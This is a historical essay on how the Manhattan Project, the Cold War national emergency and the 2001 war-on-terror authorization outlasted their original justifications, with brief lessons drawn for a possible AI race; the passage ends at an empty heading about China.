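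### Why his colleagues stayed

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat. He worked out why they stayed from conversations before he left and long afterward. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and intended to work against its further use only once peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

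Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He had left the project and was hardly a neutral judge of the colleagues who stayed. But Richard Feynman, who did stay, gave a similar account of himself. Byers reports that Feynman ruefully told the BBC, shortly before he died, that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

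The scientists who meant to raise the question later had, in effect, replaced one termination condition with another. They had started out wanting to prevent a German bomb. Now they planned to reconsider after the test or after Japan surrendered, when the bomb would already exist and the United States might have used it.

### How one purpose replaced another

Groves recorded that he and the Under Secretary of War agreed on March 27, 1945, that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead with the project.

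No other country took Germany's place in the race. Japan was a target for the bomb, but *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) explains that American intelligence dismissed the country as an atomic threat because it seemed to lack the raw materials, the industry and enough qualified physicists.

Historians disagree about when Japan became the target. On April 23, 1945, Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". In support, Makhijani cites minutes from May 1943, when senior officials thought the best place for the first bomb would be a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They worried that the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani he was amazed, because he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

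Makhijani admits that the evidence is fragmentary and that the 1943 discussion was speculative, and some evidence points the other way. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports that Groves recalled Roosevelt saying on December 30, 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, that he was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. If Groves remembered correctly, the president had not ruled Germany out even then. Wellerstein describes the shift from deterring Germany to attacking Japan as gradual, which seems the safest reading. The minutes also suggest that the two aims coexisted for a time, since officials preferred a Japanese target partly because they still feared a German bomb.

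By April 1945 the official case for the bomb no longer included deterrence. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the bomb should win the war more quickly, with fewer American deaths, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. The aim of winning the war would expire with Japan's surrender, but the aim of keeping the lead had no obvious end.

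### Money and secrecy

The project had also become too expensive to abandon easily. At times it used more top-priority ratings for scarce supplies than all other American programs combined. One War Department official joked that if it succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. Groves told the Under Secretary that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputation of everyone who had even permitted the work. Proof that Germany had no bomb did not ease these worries and arguably made them worse, because the spending now needed another justification.

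Secrecy kept the people most likely to object from learning that they had reason to object. Groves divided the work so that scientists knew little beyond their own part, and the order silencing Rotblat kept his colleagues from hearing his argument, which he alone had acted on. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the Army told younger scientists to discuss the bomb's future only in groups of two or three. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Einstein as saying later that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

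### Whose job was it to ask?

Somebody with authority could still have asked whether to continue. In 1944 Senator Harry Truman wanted to investigate the project because of its cost, but the War Department refused. That September, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan or only threaten to. Bush said the question deserved very careful discussion, but that the discussion could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Truman succeeded him in April 1945, and according to Wellerstein, neither president ever had that discussion.

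The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up after Roosevelt's death, assumed there would be a bomb and considered what to do with it. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Seven scientists in Chicago objected ten days later in the Franck Report, which urged a demonstration in an uninhabited place. Officials had asked four scientific advisers to the committee, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, how to use the weapon. The advisers replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". I can find no sign that anyone had the job of asking whether the original reason for building the bomb still held.

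Even the final decision is hard to locate. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, says that the closest thing to a presidential directive is an order that an Army general sent on July 25. It told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the bombing would continue unless someone intervened. That default changed only on August 10, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Groves (1945), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, reported that another bomb might be ready in about a week, and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it without President Truman's express authority.

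### The case for carrying on

When Germany surrendered, Japan was still fighting, and the Allies planned to invade it on November 1, expecting enormous casualties. People who kept working on the bomb because they thought it would prevent an invasion had a serious reason that didn't depend on Germany. An official American survey later concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November even without the atomic bombs, but historians still dispute this, and nobody had the survey in July 1945.

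A Soviet bomb was foreseeable too. American experts did not expect one before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The government underestimated the Soviet program after Groves had overestimated Germany's, so it was not foolish for officials to keep working in case a new competitor appeared. Others who foresaw a Soviet bomb favored the opposite policy. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb during the war, in the hope of international control, and the Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to compete in nuclear weapons for decades.

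These are arguments for a different project, though, much as Churchill's later case for bombing cities differed from his first. They might have persuaded most of the scientists, but officials never asked those who had joined to stop Hitler whether they would also build a bomb to use on Japan or to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

### What the case can show about other races

Gwern Branwen and other writers on AI have drawn on this history, which shows that a race can continue after the rival drops out. In terms of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, the chance that Germany was racing had fallen almost to zero, but the Americans continued because of what the bomb could do for them.

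One case cannot show how often this happens. This one also took place during a world war, so the United States was still fighting Japan as Germany collapsed. A peacetime AI race might have no equivalent of Japan, though commercial profit or a different foreign rival could easily become the new reason to continue. The Americans also had unusually good evidence that Germany was out of the race, because their armies overran its laboratories. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* notes that this method was not available against the Soviet Union. It would presumably not be available against China either, so a government in an AI race might never reach the certainty Groves demanded.

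In 1942, German officials considered an all-out effort to build a bomb, decided it would take too long, and kept their program small. The comparison with the American project is imperfect, because the Germans were judging feasibility rather than whether a threat had passed. But they decided before they had built the factories, when few careers or reputations depended on the answer. The American factories were already running by the time the Americans had good evidence about Germany's program.

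## What ended the Cold War emergency, and what outlived it?

After Germany and Japan surrendered, the Soviet Union became the rival that justified American nuclear weapons. This time, American officials said what would end the contest. George Kennan, a diplomat who had served in Moscow, described the end in a magazine article in 1947, and the government wrote a version of it into a secret strategy paper three years later. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so we can compare what officials said would end the emergency with what they did when it happened.

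### The end Kennan foresaw

Writing in *Foreign Affairs* under the pseudonym X, Kennan (1947) argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed capitalism would eventually fall, so they would press wherever they could and retreat wherever they met superior force. He recommended "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" and asked readers to suppose that the West could keep it up for ten to fifteen years. He thought time was probably on the West's side, because the Soviet population was exhausted, the economy was badly unbalanced, and the Communist Party had changed leaders only once, in a transfer of power that killed millions of people.

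Containment would add to these strains. Kennan predicted that the strain must eventually lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power" (included in *NSC-68*, a collection of documents on American strategy; Drew, 1994).

Mellowing is harder to recognize than a breakup. Kennan expected some Americans to announce that "the Russians have changed" whenever Moscow became friendlier for tactical reasons. He warned them to wait for a change in the internal nature of Soviet power, but did not say what would count as one. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin. By 1957 Kennan himself was proposing that both sides withdraw their troops from Germany. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the mellowing had begun, though others could have dismissed it as a trick.

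Kennan was not really describing an emergency. Because the Kremlin had no timetable, he wanted a steady policy, free of threats and bluster, that Americans could sustain for years.

### How a long contest became a crisis

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Communists took power in China that autumn, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Officials from the State and Defense Departments completed the resulting paper, NSC-68, in April 1950 under Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as the State Department's head of policy planning. NSC-68 kept Kennan's goal but was much more alarmed in tone. It warned that the country could expect "no lasting abatement of the crisis" until the nature of the Soviet system changed.

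The National Security Council's *NSC 68* contains several apparent termination conditions. An immediate objective was for the Soviet Union to accept "coexistence on tolerable terms", whether or not it gave up its ambitions. The paper's conclusions also restate two aims from 1948, which were to reduce Soviet power until it no longer threatened the peace and to bring about a basic change in how the Soviet government behaved abroad.

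These conditions could be met many years apart. The relaxation of tensions in the early 1970s was arguably coexistence on tolerable terms. Soviet conduct abroad had changed dramatically by the end of 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. An official who wanted to declare the crisis over could have chosen any date in a period of almost twenty years.

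The public could not hold the government to any of these conditions, because NSC-68 remained secret until 1975. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the paper to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", but officials also wanted the public to hear its argument. The planners brought in prominent citizens to restate its themes in short, simple sentences for speeches and press releases. In December 1950 Truman drew on its language in a broadcast warning that everything Americans believed in was in great danger.

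Some of the alarm rested on bad information. Nitze recalled in 1993 that the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later learned that only a third were at full strength and another third were little more than skeleton units. Kennan and another Soviet expert, Charles Bohlen, also thought the drafts exaggerated Moscow's wish to expand. Nitze changed the wording but never satisfied them.

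NSC-68 included no budget, though Nitze privately estimated that its program would cost about $40 billion a year, three times what the Secretary of Defense had promised to spend. Truman sent the paper back and asked for a cost estimate. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Drew reports that Truman eventually endorsed a defense budget of $48.2 billion for fiscal year 1951. After the fighting stopped in 1953, military spending stayed above $40 billion a year. The war had made the buildup politically possible, but the planners had always meant it for the longer contest with the Soviet Union.

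### Truman's emergency

On December 16, 1950, with Chinese troops driving American and allied forces back in Korea, Truman proclaimed a national emergency. He cited "recent events in Korea and elsewhere" and said that the communist aggressors' goal was to conquer the world. He declared that the country had to strengthen its defenses so that it could "repel any and all threats against our national security". No country can ever repel every threat, so the wording gave later presidents no occasion to end the emergency.

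The Cold War emergency was still in force in the early 1970s. *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), from the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, attributes this mainly to the Cold War atmosphere, in which people had come to accept the threat of war as part of everyday life. Presidents also kept finding uses for the emergency powers. Lyndon Johnson used them in 1968 to restrict American companies' investments abroad, because the country was paying out too much foreign exchange. Richard Nixon used them in 1971 to suspend a law on construction workers' wages.

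Some uses of emergency power were more mundane. *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* (Slater, 1977) describes a fire that threatened a large store of federal personnel records. The agency that manages government property needed a new building at once, so it used its emergency power to lease one without the usual limit on rent. It had that power because Truman had proclaimed an emergency in 1950. An agency official told Congress that the emergency was real but "did not relate to Korea".

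### What the senators found

Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, became interested in emergency powers because of the Vietnam War. In 1971 he proposed a study of what would happen if the government ended Truman's emergency, the only one he and his colleagues knew to be in force. The Senate set up a committee the following year, and its investigators soon discovered three more. Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed one in March 1933 to deal with the collapse of the banks. Nixon had proclaimed the others, in 1970 over a postal strike and in 1971 over a monetary crisis.

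Neither Congress nor the executive branch had a complete list of the laws that these proclamations kept in force. The special committee's staff searched a computerized copy of the federal code, which the Air Force kept in Colorado, for phrases such as "national emergency" and "invasion". They then checked several thousand results by hand and identified about 470 provisions. The committee wrote that together these provisions gave the president enough authority to rule the country without normal constitutional processes.

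That was true on paper, but daily life under the emergencies was less dramatic than it suggests. Presidents had never used hundreds of the provisions, and many covered dull matters such as advertising for bids or the permitted number of military officers. Others let the president seize property, restrict travel or take over the means of communication. The main danger was that a future president might use these powers without having to show that anything had happened since 1950.

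The senators gave two reasons why so few of the laws had an end date. Hardly anyone had foreseen that temporary emergencies would last for decades, and the administrations that drafted the laws had no interest in making their own powers easier to withdraw. Congress had also acted hastily. In 1933 the two houses debated Roosevelt's economic measures for a total of only eight hours, with a single copy of the bill on the floor. By the committee's account, Congress had given presidents their powers through ordinary legislation and then neglected to take them back, and the committee did not accuse presidents of stealing them.

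By the 1970s, another obstacle was that many departments had come to depend on emergency laws for their daily work, as the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) explained in its final report. Ending the powers at once would have disrupted functions unrelated to any crisis. The courts did not provide a way to end the powers either because, according to Slater, they would not question a proclamation to determine whether an emergency still existed.

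The government had given up its emergency powers more thoroughly after the First World War, but later presidents still found new uses for a law that survived. Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the laws behind it. Congress repealed all but a measure on food and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Roosevelt relied on that act to close the banks in 1933, Congress then extended it to peacetime emergencies, and Johnson later used it as the basis for his investment controls.

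In 1973 the committee concluded that "an emergency does not now exist". It pointed to better relations with the Soviet Union and China, the long truce in Korea and the end of American involvement in Vietnam. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act three years later, and most powers that depended on the old proclamations lapsed on September 14, 1978. (Eight statutes were exempt.)

The Soviet system had not changed in the way NSC-68 required. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States carried out one of its largest peacetime military buildups, which Congress funded through regular appropriations. The legal emergency ended more than a decade before the Cold War it was supposed to serve. The United States spent those last years without most of the powers that Truman's proclamation had unlocked, which is fairly good evidence that it had not needed them for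 some time.

### The missile gap

The emergency laws accumulated partly because nobody was counting them. The government did count Soviet missiles, and found that one of the great fears of the Cold War was unfounded.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, explain that this "missile gap" was a comparison between the missiles the United States planned to have and those analysts expected the Soviets to have. The tests gave the fear some basis, but very effective Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts, and the small number of American sources inside the country also contributed to it. Bird and Bird, who both spent their careers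 at the CIA, blame biased analysis as well.

The official intelligence estimate for 1959 projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

By then, some analysts had doubts. In April 1960 a small group from the armed services and the intelligence agencies reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. This contradicted the official estimate, so the government set up a permanent group to examine every possible Soviet missile site. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, and from August 1960 the Corona satellites covered far more of it.

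In September 1961 the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength, to 10 to 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. Even the lower figures were probably too high, and the missile gap favored the United States. A later estimate published by the State Department found that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on just four launchers at a single complex, not counting any at the test range.

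The Soviets seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first missiles, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. They had not fallen behind schedule on a huge deployment. American analysts knew roughly how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would use that full capacity.

American policy changed much less than the estimate. After Sputnik, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. According to Bird and Bird, the new estimate gave officials a basis for putting procurement in better order in 1962 and 1963. But the buildup continued, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

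The United States still had defensible reasons to keep building missiles. In the same estimate that refuted the missile gap, analysts judged that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. They also expected it to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate put the number at 205 to 235 by mid-1964. The Soviet force did grow, but later and from a much lower starting point.

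But those were reasons to prepare for a future danger, and the public had heard that the country was about to fall behind. Nobody had promised in 1958 to cancel anything if the missiles did not exist. A government that now warns of a rival's sudden lead in AI is usually making a forecast too. Even if it checks and finds no such lead, it can replace the forecast with one for a later year.

### After the Soviet Union

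The Soviet Union's dissolution satisfied every version of the end that Kennan and NSC-68 had described. Soviet power had collapsed, the system had changed, and the union had broken into fifteen countries. Nobody seriously disputed that the Cold War was over.

Much of the military effort shrank. Adjusted for inflation, American defense spending fell by roughly a third from its mid-1980s peak to the late 1990s. Active-duty personnel fell from about 2.1 million to 1.4 million. The nuclear stockpile fell from more than 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992. President George H. W. Bush stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft instead of the 75 the Air Force had planned to buy.

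These cuts count against the cynical view that governments never give anything back. They were far deeper than any that followed the discovery that there was no missile gap, probably because the end of the Cold War was so public. An official could question a secret estimate of Soviet launchers, but nobody could deny that the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Institutions created early in the Cold War remained after it ended. In 1947 Congress created the CIA, the National Security Council and what later became the Department of Defense. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill in 1991 to abolish the CIA and give its work to the State Department, but the bill failed. NATO, which Western countries had founded in 1949 largely to deter a Soviet attack, admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999.

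Secrecy changed even less. NSC-68 became public during the Cold War, but total US intelligence spending remained secret until 1997. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically once they were 25 years old, with broad exceptions. The atomic secrecy law of the early Cold War remained in force. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it. The senators of the 1970s had complained that excessive classification kept even Congress from seeing how presidents used their powers, but Slater points out that the reform they won did nothing about it.

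Part of Truman's emergency also survived in the embargo on Cuba, which rested partly on the Trading with the Enemy Act, one of the eight exempt statutes. Presidents kept renewing that authority every year, long after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had made Cuba seem so dangerous.

### Did real threats remain?

The best defense of what outlived the emergency is that the world was still dangerous. In a 1993 lecture that Drew reprints, Nitze accepted that the threats NSC-68 addressed had "vanished with the end of the Cold War". He then listed others, including conflicts in the former Soviet Union among groups that might have the most destructive weapons, and the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles. He thought the United States was in the best position to deter the Soviet successor states from using their nuclear weapons and to negotiate cuts in those arsenals.

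He was right about much of this. Russia inherited a huge arsenal, so the standoff that Walzer had called a permanent emergency continued between somewhat friendlier governments. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and North Korea was pursuing a bomb. A country with global commitments would want armed forces and an intelligence service even if it had never had a Soviet rival. Congress had also set up the main institutions by ordinary permanent law, so they did not depend on an emergency. Voters and legislators could debate whether to keep the CIA after 1991, and some did.

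Still, Nitze's list is very broad. It also includes the budget deficit, global warming, the loss of species and population growth, and he said openly that he was broadening the usual definition of American security interests. These are all real problems, but a list that long will always contain something to justify existing institutions. His condition for keeping American troops in Europe was more exact, and someone could check whether it was met. He said the United States should keep only such forces as the Europeans wanted, and "only for as long as wanted".

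New threats also justify some leftover Cold War measures much better than others. The danger of nuclear proliferation is an excellent reason to keep bomb designs secret, but it does not seem to have required keeping total intelligence spending secret. Military budgets had to compete every year with tax cuts and other programs, whereas a classified document stays classified until someone reviews it. When the State Department published the 1961 missile estimate in the 1990s, it still left out many lines, including much of the section on how well American intelligence had covered the Soviet Union. About fifty years after the missile gap turned out not to exist, the CIA released a larger collection of papers on it, with some of the missing text restored.

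## Why did the war on terror have no clear end?

The Cold War had a visible end because America's main rival was a state, and states can break up. The next long American emergency began on September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda, a network of Islamist militants led by Osama bin Laden from Afghanistan, killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. Three days later, Congress voted to authorize a war and President George W. Bush proclaimed a national emergency. Both the authorization and the emergency are still in force.

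### What Congress authorized

The main provision of the U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), a single sentence, allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. Its purpose is to prevent future international terrorism against the United States by those nations, organizations or persons.

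The 2001 authorization for the use of force was narrow in one respect. Congress defined the enemy by its part in the September 11 attacks, and no one could take part in them after they had happened. The White House had wanted authority to preempt future terrorism, whoever was behind it, but congressional leaders refused.

But Congress let the president decide who was responsible, and it set no end date, geographical limit or test of success. The stated purpose, preventing future attacks, does not supply a test either, because another attack remains possible however many years pass without one.

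Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must stop using them within 60 days unless Congress permits otherwise (Bomboy, *Looking Back*, 2026). The 2001 law gives that permission indefinitely. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat who cast the only vote against the law in either house, warned of an open-ended war without an exit strategy.

Two days after signing the law, Bush (2001) told Congress in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* that the war would last until "every terrorist group of global reach has been found, stopped, and defeated". Unlike the law, this sets a termination condition, but it would be very hard to check. Bush did not list the groups or explain how far a group's reach had to extend, and a single surviving group would keep the war going. He was also describing a much larger war than the one Congress had authorized,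 since most of the world's terrorist groups had nothing to do with September 11.

In the same speech, Bush made demands that could be checked. He told the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, release imprisoned foreigners and close the training camps. He also asked for access to the camps so that Americans could confirm they had closed. He could be this specific because the Taliban ran a government, which could comply or refuse.

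### How the authority grew

At first the government used the 2001 law against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, as almost everyone had expected. It then extended the law to their "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text. The idea comes from the law of war, which treats a country that joins a fight on the enemy's side as an enemy too. The Obama administration used the phrase in a 2009 court filing about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Judges accepted it, and Congress affirmed it for military detention in a 2011 defense act.

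Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, defined an "associated force" in a 2012 speech, published in full in *Jeh Johnson Speech at the Oxford Union* (Wittes, 2012). It had to be an organized, armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Johnson excluded propagandists, as well as "lone wolves" who absorbed al-Qaeda's ideology at home without joining it. He considered such people dangerous but left them to the police.

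This definition set limits, but it changed the kind of enemy the law covered. The law could now cover a group that entered the fight later, even one that did not exist in 2001 and so could not have planned the attacks. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula took its present form in 2009, when the network's Saudi and Yemeni branches merged, and within a few years American officials considered it the affiliate most active in plotting against the United States.

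The Obama administration also applied the law to the Islamic State (ISIS), which had begun as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Al-Qaeda's leaders had disowned ISIS in early 2014, and the two organizations fought each other in Syria. The administration argued that the law had covered ISIS when it was the Iraqi branch, and that a quarrel with al-Qaeda's leadership did not change this. By this reasoning, a group that became an enemy by joining al-Qaeda remained one after leaving. An Army captain sued in 2016 to find out whether the war against ISIS was legal, but a federal judge dismissed the case without ruling on that question.

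No single step was absurd, but each built on the previous interpretation and moved further from the original sentence. Bomboy cites a Brown University study that counted at least 22 countries in which presidents had acted under the law by 2021. *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office, objects that presidents have applied the law to "successor entities" with negligible or no ties to the September 11 attackers.

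### Johnson's tipping point

In a speech at the Oxford Union on November 30, 2012, Johnson discussed how the conflict would end. He reviewed how earlier wars had ended, citing the treaty that American and British diplomats signed at Ghent in 1814 and the cease-fire that generals negotiated in two hours in a tent in the Iraqi desert in 1991. He did not expect al-Qaeda to sign or surrender anything, and he effectively abandoned Bush's condition by concluding that it was impossible to capture or kill every terrorist who claimed a connection with the group.

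He proposed a "tipping point" in its place. The United States would eventually have killed or captured so many leaders and operatives of al-Qaeda and its affiliates that the group could no longer attempt a strategic attack on the country. The organization Congress had in mind in 2001 would then be "effectively destroyed". The armed conflict would be over, and the police and intelligence services would deal with whoever was left, with the military in reserve for imminent threats. The end of the conflict would also have affected detention, because the military's legal authority to hold prisoners generally ends when active hostilities do.

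Johnson's test is useful because it measures what the enemy can do, so the enemy doesn't have to admit defeat, and because it allows a war to end while some terrorism continues. Lawfare's *Hard Issues Raised by Jeh Johnson’s Speech* agreed that he had made "a serious attempt" to define the endgame.

It was unclear whether the tipping point depended on the strength of al-Qaeda's core alone or also on that of its affiliates. Johnson reported that the core was "degraded, disorganized and on the run", and that local franchises now carried out most of the terrorist activity. The tipping point could have seemed close to someone who looked only at the core, but further away with each new affiliate to someone who counted them too. Johnson's wording supports either reading, since he referred to the leaders of al-Qaeda "and its affiliates" and then to the destruction of al-Qaeda "as we know it". He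 also didn't say how large an attack had to be to count as strategic, or who would announce that the tipping point had been reached.

Nobody announced an end to the war on terror. The Manila Times (2015) reported that by June 2015 al-Qaeda and other groups had "metastasized", and that Johnson, by then in charge of homeland security, had to enlist the public's help in the next stages of the fight.

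### Obama's return to normal

President Obama went further in a speech at the National Defense University on May 23, 2013. He called the core of al-Qaeda "a shell of its former self" and said he wanted to work with Congress to "refine, and ultimately repeal" the 2001 authorization (Obama, 2013, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*). He promised not to sign any law expanding it and said that "this war, like all wars, must end".

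Obama's reasoning contains a different test from Johnson's. He argued that the scale of the threat had come to resemble what the country faced before September 11, and he cited attacks from the 1980s and 1990s, including the bombings of the Marine barracks in Lebanon and of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie. The United States had not responded to those attacks with a worldwide war, so if the danger had returned to its old level, the exceptional response could end. This test is easier to apply than Johnson's because anyone can count past attacks, but the count may not reveal what a group is preparing. There were few attacks of any size on American soil in the months before September 2001.

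Obama also said victory would consist of things like parents taking their children to school and fans going to a ball game. This measure was less useful because Americans were already doing these things when he spoke in May 2013, so the war was already over by that standard.

Congress did not repeal the 2001 authorization. ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and Obama soon relied on that law to fight the group. He kept his promise not to sign an expansion of the law, but his lawyers interpreted it broadly enough to cover ISIS. In 2015 he asked Congress for a separate authorization against ISIS that would lapse after three years, but neither house voted on it.

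### Leaving Afghanistan

President Biden used a third test in April 2021, when he announced that American troops would leave Afghanistan. He argued that the United States had achieved its two goals there, which were to punish the people behind September 11 and to make sure that nobody could use the country as a base for another attack on America. He refused to keep extending the deployment in the hope of ideal conditions for leaving.

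By returning to the original purpose, Biden avoided having to show that terrorism was defeated or that Afghanistan was stable. Stability would have been hard to show, because the Taliban retook Kabul two weeks before the last troops left on August 30. A year later, an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in the center of the city. The strike was probably evidence both that al-Qaeda's leaders had found shelter there again and that the United States could reach them without an army on the ground.

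The withdrawal ended almost twenty years of fighting in Afghanistan, but the legal authority to fight remained because Congress had never confined the war to that country. Biden also renewed the national emergency on September 9, 2021, ten days after the last troops left. His notice, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2021), referred to a "continuing and immediate threat of further attacks".

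### An emergency in its twenty-sixth year

That emergency is separate from the war authorization. Bush's proclamation increased the president's power to mobilize troops and the National Guard, and a companion order let the government impose sanctions on people and groups it designated as terrorists. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that every president since Bush has renewed both.

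A president has to renew the proclamation every year, but the published reason is only one clause. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), President Trump kept the emergency in force "because the terrorist threat continues". Biden had used the same words in 2022, and Trump used them again in September 2026. The claim is true, but it would also have been true in 1988 or 1998, when there was no such emergency. The threat would end only if terrorism disappeared, which Obama had said no president could promise.

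The threat has also changed. *America built a fortress after 9/11* (Lachter, 2026) reports that the FBI now considers lone actors radicalized online the greatest terrorist danger. Johnson had placed such people outside the war. An official can still truthfully say that terrorism continues, even if much of the danger now comes from people the war was never meant to cover.

Bomboy reports that the government has recently cited the 2001 authorization for detention at Guantánamo, strikes on ISIS in Nigeria, and operations against ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria. In December 2025, Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie introduced a bill to repeal it, but the bill has not progressed. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the authorization beyond any reasonable interpretation, but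 Goldsmith (2026) considers it "not terribly important today" in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*.

Goldsmith's view is less reassuring than it sounds, because presidents increasingly rely on their own constitutional powers as commander in chief, as Trump did for military action against Iran. If they can fight without the authorization, repealing it would remove only one of several justifications. Senator Rand Paul made a related complaint about American strikes on alleged drug boats in 2025. Paul, quoted in Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), said that when asked why the people on board are terrorists, the administration answers, "Because we said they're terrorists".

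### What happened to the Iraq authorizations

Congress did repeal two other war authorizations, the 1991 one for the Gulf War and the 2002 one for the invasion of Iraq, in a defense act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025. According to Roll Call, Congress had last repealed a war authorization in 1971, when it withdrew the one for Vietnam.

These two laws named a state, so it was much easier to tell when their purposes had lapsed. Iraqi troops left Kuwait in 1991, and Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003. The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* describes the aims of both laws as "achieved long ago". By 2025 hardly anyone disagreed, and the Senate approved the repeal by unanimous consent.

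Even so, Congress took more than 22 years after Saddam's fall to repeal the 2002 law. The House first voted for repeal in 2019, but negotiators removed the provision from the final bill. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the law, which was written for Iraq, as authority for killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. The House voted for repeal three more times by 2022, and the Senate passed its own version in 2023, but none of these became law. Another authorization, from 1957, allows force in the Middle East to counter the influence of the Soviet Union. No president has invoked it, and *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization*, from Sen. Lee's office, describes it as the longest-active authorization of its kind.

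Naming a state makes the end easier to recognize, but someone still has to act on it, and busy legislators have little reason to hurry to repeal an unused law.

### Was an open-ended law the right tool?

There is a case for the open-ended authorization Congress passed in 2001. Al-Qaeda quickly moved from Afghanistan into Pakistan and then dispersed into regional branches. If Congress had listed its enemies by name, a group could have escaped the law by splitting or changing its name, and a fixed end date might have encouraged al-Qaeda to wait. When ISIS seized Mosul, Obama could fight it under the 2001 authorization, even though Congress never voted on his request for a new one. The United States has also not suffered another attack on the scale of September 11, though it is hard to know how much the authorization contributed to that.

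These are good reasons to let a president add enemies quickly, but not to let the additions stand forever without a vote or to leave success undefined. In 2018 Senators Bob Corker and Tim Kaine proposed a law that would have named the groups covered, allowed the president to add others, and given Congress a quick way to vote to remove them. It never reached the Senate floor, but it shows that a law can give the president flexibility and still state limits.

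### Would a race with China be different?

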